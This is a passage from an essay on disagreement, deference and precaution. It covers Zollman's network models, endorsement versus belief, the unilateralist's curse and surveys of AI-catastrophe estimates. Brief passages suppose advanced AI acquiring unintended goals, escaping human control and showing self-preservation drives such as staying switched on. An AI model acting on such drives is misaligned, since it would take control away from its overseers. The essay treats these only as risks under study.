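A field can also lose its minority view because its members share their results too quickly. Zollman (2007) showed this with simulated researchers choosing between two treatments. The researchers know that the old treatment works half the time and that the new one works either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time. The true rate is 50.1%. In each round, every researcher gives patients the treatment she currently thinks is better, then updates her credence on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.

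A researcher who tries the new treatment on 1,000 patients should expect 501 successes, but chance will often move that number by 16 in either direction. If everyone sees everyone's results, an unlucky run can lead the whole group to go back to the old treatment. Then nobody tests the new one, so no new evidence can correct the mistake. When each researcher hears from only two neighbours, misleading results spread more slowly, and somebody is more likely to keep testing. Groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more often right.

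The group goes wrong because the researchers collect evidence only about the option they already favour. They share their actual results, so this isn't an information cascade, and asking for their independent impressions wouldn't solve the problem.

In 2010 Zollman wrote that such a group needs transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to stop people from abandoning a good theory too early, but not so long that they never agree. Either giving the researchers stubborn opinions at the start or limiting their contact can provide it. The glossary entry *transient diversity* quotes Zollman's warning that doing both makes the diversity too stable and gives worse results than either alone.

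*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) later reran the simulations with other numbers and found that limiting contact helped noticeably only when there were few researchers, they collected little data at a time and the treatments were very similar. In other cases it just slowed everyone down. With six researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, raising the new treatment's success rate from 50.1% to 51% cut the sparser group's advantage to about two percentage points. At 53% the advantage had effectively disappeared, because researchers could easily tell a good treatment from a bad one.

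*Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) based similar simulations on records of real people's contacts. Groups reached the wrong consensus only when everyone was connected to everyone else, and only on the harder problems.

Rosenstock and her co-authors conclude that nobody should advise researchers to communicate less, since people can seldom tell whether a real field meets the conditions. They think the benefit of transient diversity is much better supported. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of the field, Zollman (2025) agrees that diversity helps mainly on hard problems. Laboratory experiments also suggest that diversity can help, since groups searching for good solutions have sometimes done better when their members saw less of each other's work. But Zollman warns that methods of preserving diversity delay agreement, and that some can polarise a community.

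Endorsement seems to provide the same benefit without requiring anyone to withhold results or hold an unreasonable belief. A researcher can keep testing the unpopular treatment while believing that it is probably worse, and her work keeps producing evidence about it. But she bears the burden, while everyone benefits from the evidence. Zollman notes that individuals left to themselves may therefore explore too little, which is a reason for funders to pay people to explore.

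### Where research ends and policy begins

Fleisher limits endorsement to inquiry. Someone placing a bet, engineering something or giving advice on public policy should go by their beliefs and credences, which depend only on the evidence. A theory may be well worth investigating because it is neglected or easy to test, but neither fact is a reason to rely on it when designing a bridge.

Lewis makes much the same distinction using the example of Scott Sumner, an economist who would research his own models but enact the consensus. Sumner says his view looks right from inside his own mind, but from 20,000 miles out in space he sees no objective reason to prefer it to the view of Paul Krugman, an economist who disagrees with him. Lewis adds that if everyone only deferred, nobody would discover anything for others to defer to.

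Lewis also compares successful contrarians to venture capitalists, because their bold guesses are right more often than chance would predict but still wrong more often than not. Lewis recommends that they treat a contrarian hunch as a reason to look further and rely on the consensus in the meantime, which is a good description of pursuing a view without believing it.

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3 on her own reasoning and 0.05 after weighing other people's opinions. Her higher figure comes from a particular account of how AI systems might acquire goals that nobody gave them. Most of her colleagues think the account is wrong, and she now gives it a credence of 0.05 herself.

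She can still endorse the account at work by arguing for it at a workshop, assuming it when she decides which experiment to run next, and spending two years looking for the behaviour it predicts. But if an official asks her how likely it is to be true, she should say 0.05, and she should use the same figure when she helps a company decide whether a system is safe to release. That probability may still justify a modest precaution, but this depends on the stakes, not on her research commitments.

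Kitcher's first model suggests that a low credence in her own account doesn't settle whether she should commit those two years, because she also needs to know how many people are working on the leading account and whether they could still use her help. Suppose the leading account has a maximum chance of 0.8 of yielding the right explanation, and hers has a maximum of 0.05. If each new person closes about 18% of the remaining gap between an account's current chance and its maximum, the 15th researcher in the field should already be working on her account. If each closes only about 2%, nobody should work on it until the 140th.

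Some of her decisions are borderline. Writing a grant proposal is part of research, but she is also asking a funder to spend money that could go elsewhere, so she should say how likely she thinks the account is as well as why it deserves study. Building a monitor for her own experiment is research, while installing it in a product that millions of people use is engineering, and AI researchers often do both in the same month. A workable rule is that she can rely on her endorsement if all that would be lost, should the account be false, is her time and a grant whose funder knows the odds, but she should rely on her credence if other people could be harmed in ways they haven't agreed to.

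Accepting or pursuing a view for years without believing it may be difficult. Soter thinks people accept a claim by suppressing the usual effects of their actual beliefs, using the same mental abilities that let an angry person speak calmly. That makes acceptance psychologically plausible, but being able to do this during an argument doesn't necessarily mean being able to do it throughout a career. Lewis suspects that most people can't bear to spend their lives on a view they think is probably a dead end, and that those who make great discoveries may need to be overconfident. If so, Lewis thinks their community should correct for the overconfidence without celebrating it. One way would be to let these researchers choose their own research but have someone else write the policy advice.

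### Careers

Choosing a career is both a decision about what to research and a bet with several years of your life, which helps explain why the dispute in the comments on Aird's *Independent impressions* is hard to settle. Aird wants people to choose based on their all-things-considered beliefs, while a commenter wants them to follow their independent impressions, so that their combined choices roughly match what the community ought to believe.

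Kitcher's example of 20 chemists can be used to test the commenter's proposal. Method I was twice as likely to succeed as method II. If the chemists' impressions split two to one in favor of method I and each chemist follows their own, about 13 use method I and seven use method II. The field then has a 78% chance of success, almost as high as with the best possible division. If they all instead adopt the belief that method I is better and act on it, the chance is 59%.

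But the proposal works this well only if people's impressions divide them usefully among the options. If the chemists all learned from the same textbook and only one of them favours method II, following their impressions gives a 64% chance of success. The proposal also works less well when a project keeps benefiting from extra people. If each new chemist closed only about 2% of the gap, they would have a 20% chance of success if they all worked on method I, compared with 18% if they split 13 to seven.

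Aird's main answer was that people differ in what they are good at. Alice, for example, might be better suited to Bob's favourite project than to her own. Suppose each could do four units of work a year on the other's favourite project but only one on their own. They would produce one unit of each if they followed their impressions and four of each if they swapped. Aird has them trust each other's judgment, but with these numbers they don't need to. Alice gets more of what she cares about even if she thinks Bob's project is worthless, as long as he keeps his side of the bargain.

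Aird also compared the proposal to an economy in which people first decide whether plumbing, politics or physics is the most important thing and then go into it, whatever their skills. Aird doubted that everyone could form a well-informed impression on every question relevant to a career, and argued that some people should specialise in working out what the community ought to believe, so that others can rely on them and get on with their own work.

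Aird suggests that people who share a belief can still spread their work, as an investor does with a portfolio, but this requires them to know where effort is already going. In Muldoon and Weisberg's simulations, scientists who could see only their neighbours' choices all chose the easier project. Following your own impression doesn't require knowing what anyone else is doing. That alone may make it the better rule in a field where nobody keeps track of where effort is going.

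The commenter's own rules of thumb were more moderate than the original proposal. One was to defer when there is an incentive to, such as a job offer to work on the more fashionable problem. An offer like that can be evidence that someone with a view of the whole field thinks too few people are working on the problem. But it may just reflect fashion, so it is worth asking the employer why the job exists.

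The other rule was to consider why people disagree with you before moving far toward their view. Most people who had thought about existential risk seemed less worried than Aird about an unrecoverable dystopia. They might have had a specific argument that Aird hadn't heard, or they might have given the subject little thought because it wasn't fashionable. If they had given it little thought, their opinion deserves less weight, and the subject is more worth pursuing because another researcher is likely to add most on neglected questions.

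The minority researcher can therefore follow Aird's advice and still pursue her own account, if her all-things-considered belief is that this is the best use of her time. But that belief should also reflect other people's opinions. Her colleagues may think her account is probably false and still be glad that someone is testing it, or they may think that three people have already tried and that the tests can't work. She should ask them whether her account is worth pursuing as well as whether it is true.

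## Whether high stakes justify acting on a minority view

A researcher who pursues an account she thinks is probably false shouldn't rely on it when other people could get hurt. But if the account predicts a catastrophe, she may feel that the stakes change this. She could mean that a small all-things-considered credence in disaster can justify an expensive precaution, which is often true and easy to show. Or she could mean that when enough is at stake, she may act on her own impression even though she doesn't fully believe it, but she would need a separate argument for that.

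### How stakes lower the threshold

Suppose a measure costs C and removes a fraction r of a risk. The disaster has probability p and would cause a loss of L, so without the measure you expect to lose pL. The measure saves rpL on average, and it pays when rpL is greater than C. Dividing both sides by rL gives the threshold:

p > C / (rL)

Suppose Nadia, an engineer, has inspected an old dam above a town. From her own reasoning, she puts the chance that it will fail at 0.3. Most engineers who have studied it say 0.02, and after weighing their opinions she settles on 0.05. A failure would cost £1 billion, and reinforcing the dam would halve the risk. If the work costs £10 million, it is worth doing when the chance of failure is above 10 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 0.02. Nadia's all-things-considered estimate of 0.05 is above that, so she should support the work without relying on her independent estimate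 of 0.3.

If the work costs £100 million, the threshold rises to 0.2, which lies between her two figures. At 0.05 the work saves only £25 million on average, so she should oppose it. If there were also a second, larger town downstream, and a failure would cost £10 billion, the threshold would fall back to 0.02 and the work would again be worth paying for. But the second town doesn't make the dam weaker or the other engineers less reliable, so Nadia's credence should still be 0.05.

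If high stakes entitled Nadia to act on her own impression, her colleague Omar would be entitled to act on his. Omar also believes 0.05 after weighing everyone's opinions, but his own impression is 0.001. Acting on that, he would refuse to reinforce the dam even with two towns below it. Some disasters would therefore become more likely if people trusted their own impressions whenever the stakes were high. Nadia probably wants to follow a different rule and lean toward whichever credence is more alarming. She would then sometimes have to act on somebody else's impression.

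High stakes do give her a good reason to find out whether her impression is right. Suppose a survey could establish for certain whether the dam will fail without reinforcement. With a loss of £1 billion and works costing £100 million, the survey has a 5% chance of leading to a net saving of £400 million. It is therefore worth up to £20 million, even though the works aren't yet worth paying for.

### Choosing by the worst case

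Nadia could object that she should never have combined everyone's opinions into a single probability of 0.05. She could instead hold an imprecise credence, which is a set of probabilities, such as everything from 0.02 to 0.3.

There are respectable reasons to represent disagreement with a set of probabilities. Wheeler and Elkin (2016) argue in *Resolving Peer Disagreement Through Imprecise Probabilities* that if peers agree that one fact is irrelevant to another, a way of settling their disagreement should preserve that judgment. No standard Bayesian method does, and neither does linear averaging, as the example of two coin flips showed. A set of probabilities preserves it because the flips stay independent under each probability in the set.

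Nadia can't decide what to do from a set of probabilities alone; she also needs a rule for choosing. Troffaes (2018) compares several in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*. Under the cautious one, Γ-maximin, she works out each option's expected result using the probability in the set that is least favourable to it, then chooses the option with the best of these results. With £1 billion at stake and works costing £100 million, the least favourable probability for both options is 0.3. Leaving the dam alone then has an expected cost of £300 million, and reinforcing it has an expected cost of £250 million (£100 million for the work and £150 million for the remaining risk). So under this rule Nadia should reinforce the dam, just as if she believed her own 0.3.

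This is the most promising argument that high stakes justify acting on an impression, but it has several weaknesses. One is that imprecise credences don't require such a cautious rule. The forum question *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* describes an alternative called maximality, on which you prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the set. You may choose any option unless you prefer another to it. Reinforcing the dam is better at a probability of 0.3, but at 0.02 it costs £110 million on average, while leaving the dam alone costs £20 million. Maximality therefore permits either choice.

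Γ-maximin also gives Nadia's view no extra weight for being her own. If another engineer's estimate is 0.4, the decision depends on 0.4, and her 0.3 makes no difference. The number of people who hold each opinion doesn't matter either. One engineer at 0.3 and a hundred at 0.02 give the same range as an even split. The result therefore depends almost entirely on who counts as informed, since adding one alarmist can raise the top of the range, however many moderates there are.

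Γ-maximin can also lead someone to turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose your credence in a claim ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. One bet pays £15 if the claim is false and loses £10 if it is true, and a second does the reverse. Each has a negative expected value at one end of your range, so under Γ-maximin you would decline both if you considered them one at a time, although taking both guarantees £5. Adam Elga and others have argued that no plausible decision theory fits imprecise credences. *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* tries to answer that challenge.

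The biggest difficulty is that acting has worst cases too. Suppose some engineers think there is a 10% chance that the building work itself would bring down the dam. On the most pessimistic estimate, reinforcing it now costs about £335 million on average, compared with £300 million for doing nothing. The worst-case rule now favours leaving the dam alone, even though nobody has become less worried about the original weakness.

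Other cautious rules don't use probabilities. Under maximin, you choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, you work out how far each option could fall short of the best choice you could have made had you known the facts, then choose the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which agree only in special cases. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) discusses both in connection with AI.

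In a simple choice like Nadia's, she would pay up to rL, or £500 million, under maximin, as though the dam were certain to fail. Under minimax regret, she would pay up to half of that, as though the chance of failure were 0.5. So these rules don't support acting on 0.3 either, because neither uses anyone's estimate of the odds, including Nadia's.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a proposed treaty to halt work toward superintelligence, and describes the harm that could follow from a wrong decision either way. Wrongly refusing to sign could mean human extinction. A country that wrongly halted would lose economic, military, scientific and medical benefits, and could fall behind countries that didn't comply. If those were the only possible harms, a worst-case rule would favour the treaty. But someone could easily add that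 a less careful country might build the dangerous system anyway, or that a halt might leave humanity without a defence against some other catastrophe. If either choice could end in extinction, a worst-case rule can't decide between them, and people have to ask how likely each outcome is.

### Moral caution under disagreement

Another argument for caution starts from moral disagreement. Matheson (2016), in *Moral Caution and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that you shouldn't do something if, having thought about it, you ought either to believe that it is seriously wrong or to suspend judgment about whether it is, and you know that refraining isn't wrong.

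A later paper on the principle, *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement*, illustrates it with Vlad, who is about to crush a car in a junkyard. One friend screams that her daughter has climbed inside. Another says he is quite sure she hasn't. Vlad doesn't know whom to believe, but he knows there is nothing wrong with waiting, so he must wait, even if the car turns out to be empty.

Holding a minority view about a grave danger isn't enough to invoke the principle, because the principle depends on what you should believe after taking the experts into account. The later paper distinguishes experts in disarray, whose opinions are widely spread, from experts with a clear dominant view. When they are in disarray, you should suspend judgment, and the principle can apply. When there is a dominant view, it is reasonable to believe it. If nearly all the experts think an action is harmless,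 a dissenter who accepts this should believe them, and the principle's first condition isn't met. According to the paper, an action with an 89% chance of being permissible also isn't risky enough for the principle to forbid it.

The threshold formula is more demanding than this in Vlad's case. He should wait even if he thinks there is only a 1% chance that the girl is in the car, because he loses almost nothing by waiting. Having little to lose can justify caution even when the principle doesn't apply.

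The condition about refraining is just as restrictive. Matheson applies the principle to eating meat for pleasure, because experts disagree about whether that is seriously wrong and almost nobody thinks it is wrong to abstain. The principle does not settle whether to do cancer research on animals, because some people think the experiments are seriously wrong and others think it would be seriously wrong to give up research that could save human lives. Halting AI development is more like giving up cancer research than giving up meat, at least if AI could bring large medical benefits. Delaying one product for a week is much closer to Vlad's case.

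### Precaution about AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads LawZero, a non-profit working on safe AI, has made the best-known case for precaution. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the precautionary principle applies because losing control of AI would be extremely harmful and nobody can say how likely it is. They take the principle to mean evaluating risks carefully before taking them and avoiding experiments that could end in catastrophe.

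In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said there is no guarantee that companies' current safety methods will fail, but that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" wasn't acceptable to him. This is a claim about how much risk is acceptable. Someone who has deferred a long way to more optimistic colleagues may still put the chance above 1%, and can agree with Bengio without adopting his view of the danger. He drew the fairly modest conclusion that researchers should try several approaches to safety.

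The one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety depends on the same reasoning. Its signatories, including Bengio, Hinton and the heads of several AI companies, say that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, so people with very different credences can all sign it, as long as each credence is high enough to make the risk a priority.

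Bengio put the point more strongly in October 2026, writing in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." Taken literally, this sets a threshold of zero, which no policy could meet, because a halt also carries some risk of catastrophe. It makes more sense as a claim about consent. The month before, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he had acknowledged that the future is "uncertain and debated" and said that decisions affecting everybody should be made by everybody. If a few companies have no right to gamble with other people's lives, that remains true even when they think the danger is low, so this argument doesn't depend on whose credence is correct.

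Precaution also has a more technical defence when one option is familiar and the other could bring surprises nobody has thought of. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that counts only the known risks will make the unfamiliar option look better than it is. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) works out when this justifies choosing the familiar option. The result depends on how much weight you give the unforeseen and the minimum amount by which it would be worse than the familiar option. Suppose the unfamiliar option is £50 million better on everything you have foreseen. If you give the unforeseen a weight of 0.1, precaution is justified only if the surprises would be at least £500 million worse than the familiar option.

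This argument gives some support to caution about AI, since a world with superintelligent machines would be stranger than one without them. But optimists should allow for surprises too, so everyone has reason to raise their estimate of the danger somewhat. The argument doesn't give extra weight to the view of whoever was most worried at the start.

Precaution may also affect how people form beliefs. Elkin (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, discusses Martin Peterson's proposal that the precautionary principle is better understood as a guide to what decision-makers should believe than to what they should do. If Nadia has already raised her credence because experts disagree and a mistake would be terrible, she shouldn't then choose by the worst case for the same reason, because she would be counting her caution twice.

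### Responsibility for one's own judgment

A different argument appeals to personal responsibility. Nadia will have to live with what she does, and "the other engineers thought it was fine" may sound like an excuse. This worry is stronger in ethics, where many people find it troubling to adopt a view merely because somebody else holds it. Matheson treats this as a puzzle to be solved in *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?*

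Bengio's history shows why someone might distrust deference. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he recalled accepting arguments that AI researchers commonly used to dismiss catastrophic risks. He later called this motivated reasoning, since he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. If many of his colleagues did the same, their reassurance was weaker evidence than it seemed.

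But the experts' bias is a reason to give their opinions less weight, which raises the all-things-considered credence. A person who has already made this correction and still ends up at 0.05 can't use the same bias again to justify raising it to 0.3.

Deferring doesn't hand over responsibility either, because Nadia still decides whom to trust and how far. If a surgeon thinks a patient needs a risky operation and her equally good colleagues all disagree, she doesn't take more responsibility by ignoring them. The patient bears the consequences if she is wrong, and he would want her to use everything she knows, including her colleagues' opinions.

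Personal responsibility carries more weight when the person acting also bears most of the cost. Bengio's October essay asks safety-minded employees to leave the leading AI companies. A researcher who resigns gives up her own salary and influence, and nobody else has to share her view. She may also refuse to take part in something she finds wrong without claiming to know that it will end badly. (Her departure could still affect others if she was the one catching dangerous mistakes.)

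Some of those employees may not need to appeal to their independent impressions. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in 2026, describing colleagues who stay although they think there is "a decent chance the whole thing just spirals out of control." If they believe that after considering everyone's views, their credence could already justify acting, but they doubt it would help. In the formula, r is small for one person acting alone.

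### Very small probabilities

Under the threshold formula, any probability above zero can justify any cost if L is large enough. Suppose a stranger says he will use magic to kill a trillion people unless you give him £10. If you value each life at £1 million, and paying him would remove the whole risk, the threshold is one in 100 quadrillion. You may not be able to rule out his story with that much confidence, but you still shouldn't pay him.

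This is one form of a more general problem with infinite or unbounded value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts among four major challenges to expected utility theory, the standard theory behind the formula. The problem can arise without any stranger. Suppose the chance of losing £1 billion is one in ten, the chance of losing £10 billion is one in 50, the chance of losing £100 billion is one in 250, and so on. Each step adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the total has no limit. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites work by the economist Martin Weitzman and others as showing that aggressive precaution is warranted when uncertainty about a catastrophe is this deep, because the usual calculations break down. But one could equally conclude that nobody should base decisions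 on a calculation that has broken down.

A natural remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, but then your decision depends on how you divide up the risks. If you ignore anything less likely than one in a million, you could take a million independent risks of one in two million each, with a 39% chance that at least one leads to disaster. Another remedy is to put an upper limit on how bad an outcome can be, but then further deaths hardly count beyond some point.

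Nadia's 0.05 is far larger than the probabilities this objection concerns, and people routinely insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. The objection is a problem for arguments that rest on multiplying a minute probability by an astronomical loss, but it doesn't show that small credences are never worth acting on.

Your own impression can determine a decision even after you have deferred almost entirely to others. Suppose your impression is 0.3, everyone else says one in a million, and you give yourself a weight of only one in 10,000. Linear averaging gives about 31 in a million, nearly all of which comes from your impression. Averaging log-odds gives barely more than one in a million. If the stakes justify acting above a threshold of ten in a million, you would act under the first rule but not the second. A person in that position should be very wary of the result, because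 the case for acting depends entirely on a weight that nobody could estimate so precisely.

### The unilateralist's curse

So far Nadia has been deciding alone, but often several people could each take a step that affects everyone, and then it matters who goes first. In 1859, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two to hunt, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

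Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this story to illustrate a general problem. Suppose a step would be harmful, n people could each take it, and each has an independent probability p of misjudging it as good. The chance that at least one of them takes it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten people are each 10% likely to make the mistake, the chance that at least one of them makes it is 65%. All ten may be careful and well-meaning, with no bias toward acting, but the most optimistic of them decides for everybody. An auction has the same structure. As Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, the other bidders may all think the winner paid too much. The 65% figure assumes that the errors are independent. If all ten relied on the same report, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance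 would be only 10%.

In the case of the curse, Ash's reasoning about her vote counts against the lone dissenter. Ash asked what would be true if her vote made a difference, and found that two teammates would have to agree with her. But if any of ten people could take a step, your choice to take it makes a difference only if the other nine decline. Suppose each of you judges independently and is right 90% of the time, and the step was as likely to be good as bad beforehand. If you alone think it is good, the odds are about 43 million to one that you are wrong. Real judgments overlap far too much for such extreme odds, and the others may have declined because they never considered the question. But unless you know that they haven't considered it, their restraint is evidence that you are wrong.

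### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and his co-authors propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, enough that the group no longer acts too often. They call this the principle of conformity and describe three ways to follow it.

People can share their evidence and reasoning, which may end the disagreement. If they can't talk, each can correct for the unilateralist's curse by requiring a larger expected benefit before acting. In a simple model where either of two people could act alone, each should act only if the estimated benefit is more than about half the size of a typical error in their estimates. With four people, the threshold rises to the full size of a typical error.

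The third way is for each person to keep her own opinion of the step but let the group decide whether to take it, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest of the ten decide, cuts the chance of a harmful step from 65% to 10%. With a majority vote, the chance falls to about one in 7,000, because at least six people would have to make the same mistake independently. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and settled on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the next year.

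Giving everyone a veto can make beneficial projects too easy to block. If any one of ten people can block a beneficial step, and each independently has a 10% chance of misjudging it as harmful, someone will block it 65% of the time. So the principle of conformity that Bostrom and his co-authors propose also restrains a worried minority that could stop a project by itself.

The principle has exceptions. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong. Bostrom and his co-authors admit that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, a concession that the critical essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises. They suggest that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who did damage. They also argue that past societies may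 have been so hostile to dissent that a tendency to act alone brought them closer to the right balance. Where people already face strong pressure to keep quiet, more conformity would make things worse.

Ellsberg's case also raises the question of whose opinion counts. Few of his colleagues would have voted for the leak, but many members of the public might have. A vote among only those able to take a step can be skewed, because some people who thought it a bad idea will never have acquired the means. For example, the companies able to build the most powerful AI systems are mostly run by people who thought building them was worthwhile, so agreement among those companies is weak evidence that building them is safe. The unilateralist's curse is therefore at least as much a problem for the most confident developer as for the most frightened critic.

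### Which steps need agreement

The curse is worst when a step is irreversible. If others can reverse it, the group suffers only the damage done before they do. Suppose a harmful step would do £1 billion of damage if permanent, but others can reverse it after it has done £20 million. With a 65% chance that someone takes it, the expected loss is £13 million instead of £650 million. Bostrom and his co-authors warn, however, that people may waste effort reversing each other's work, or notice the harm too late. Some steps that look reversible aren't, such as a pause that lets a reckless competitor take a permanent lead.

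People can usually argue for a minority view without first getting others to agree with it. A speaker who is wrong does little damage unless she persuades other people, and they can look for her mistake first. Research is similar, because it mostly produces evidence that everybody can use. Both may require agreement when the information itself is dangerous. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV, and one of them mentions it at a conference against the wishes of the rest, a disclosure that can't be undone.

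Large precautions usually need other people's cooperation. Bengio wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that if the world could solve its coordination problem perfectly, it could "just" apply the precautionary principle collectively. One person can't bring about that kind of restraint alone, but she can help persuade others that they need it.

Nadia can publish her calculations and press for a survey without waiting for the other engineers to agree. If she runs the dam, she can lower the water a little while they check her work, since a few days of rain will replace it. She shouldn't use her own estimate of 0.3 as grounds for emptying the reservoir that two towns drink from.

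## When the gap between the two credences changes a decision about AI risk

Nadia's two estimates led to the same decision about a £10 million repair to the dam but different decisions about a £100 million one. The same can happen with AI risk, but nobody can check that risk directly, as engineers can by inspecting a dam, and people disagree about who the experts are.

Suppose Lena, who advises a minister on technology, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% on her own reasoning. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a similar impression among the audience at a Harvard event, whose median answer beforehand fell in the 40–60% range. The question was slightly adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5%. If Lena takes a linear average that gives the researchers' median four-fifths of the weight and her own estimate one-fifth,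 she gets 14%.

### What the surveys found

The researchers' figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed 2,778 people in autumn 2023, so its results are already somewhat dated. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and 38% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

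The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has newer figures, from May and June 2026. The institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median answer was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. AI in late 2026 already looks like more than an assistant, so the higher figure is probably more relevant.

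People who work on existential risk give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in the field gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%. Individual researchers at AI companies have given figures in the same range. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high," according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

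Older estimates were lower. Hadshar describes a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 89 experts debated such questions for months. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among the superforecasters and 3% among the specialists in AI risk.

The last column below shows where Lena would end up if she gave each group four-fifths of the weight.

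| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Lena's credence after deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 10% |
| AI-risk specialists, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 14% |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 2% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 10% | 18% |
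| Leaders in existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% | 30% |

Her answer varies from 10%, the lowest that linear averaging allows her, to 30%, depending on whom she asks.

The rows don't all measure the same thing. For example, a world where everyone survives under machine control would count as a catastrophe in the third row but not the fifth, and the reverse is true of a plague that killed a billion people.

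Respondents also don't usually say whether a figure is their impression or their all-things-considered belief. If many had already moved toward their colleagues' views, Lena would count some of those views twice. But respondents may not know their colleagues' views very well. In the survey's preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), 44% of the 671 people asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform humans at every task, and only 10% thought they disagreed a lot. Yet the dates people gave varied enormously, so researchers who adjusted toward what they thought was the consensus may have been wrong that there was one.

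### How much the wording matters

The researchers randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% for the version about extinction or severe disempowerment from future AI advances. It was 10% for a version limited to cases in which humans were unable to control advanced AI, even though this is one way for the first outcome to happen and so can't be more likely. Describing a particular cause seems to have made respondents think the outcome was more likely.

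People's estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute study, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when the researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X".

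AI Impacts, which runs the survey of researchers, doubts in its *FAQ* that respondents wrote 5% when they meant something tiny. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would put 0 or 1. And if 5% were a careless overestimate, researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very capable machines should have given lower figures than those who hadn't, but their figures were similar or somewhat higher. These are good reasons to think the respondents meant roughly what they wrote, but they don't show that 5% is right.

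If the experts' estimate were 1 in 15 million instead of 5%, Lena's linear average would fall only to about 10%, the lowest it can go however small their estimate is. But if she averaged log-odds, her credence would fall to about 1 in 550,000, and almost no precaution would be worth taking.

### Whom to count as an expert

Lena would have trouble settling the matter by finding the real experts. AI researchers know the technology, but building AI systems doesn't teach them to forecast a catastrophe. Superforecasters have good records, but mostly on questions whose answers become known within a few years. People who specialise in AI risk have studied the question most, but many chose the field because they were already worried, which is the same problem Lewis met with philosophers of religion.

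Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found two clusters of opinion. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while the other expects advanced AI to behave like an agent with its own drives toward self-preservation. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Of all respondents, 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on.

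This could be a reason to give less weight to the unconcerned respondents, since they haven't heard the arguments they reject. But people who find a danger implausible don't usually learn the terms used to discuss it, so the lack of concern may have come first. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with practical machine learning. The sample is small, too. About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and only about ten were safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme.

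The people who answer a survey can skew it in less obvious ways. A critic of the February meeting's survey complained that the organisers had mostly invited people who shared an outlook, then encouraged them to read memos by prominent members of that group. An organiser conceded that an event about existential risk attracts people who worry about it, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic believed.

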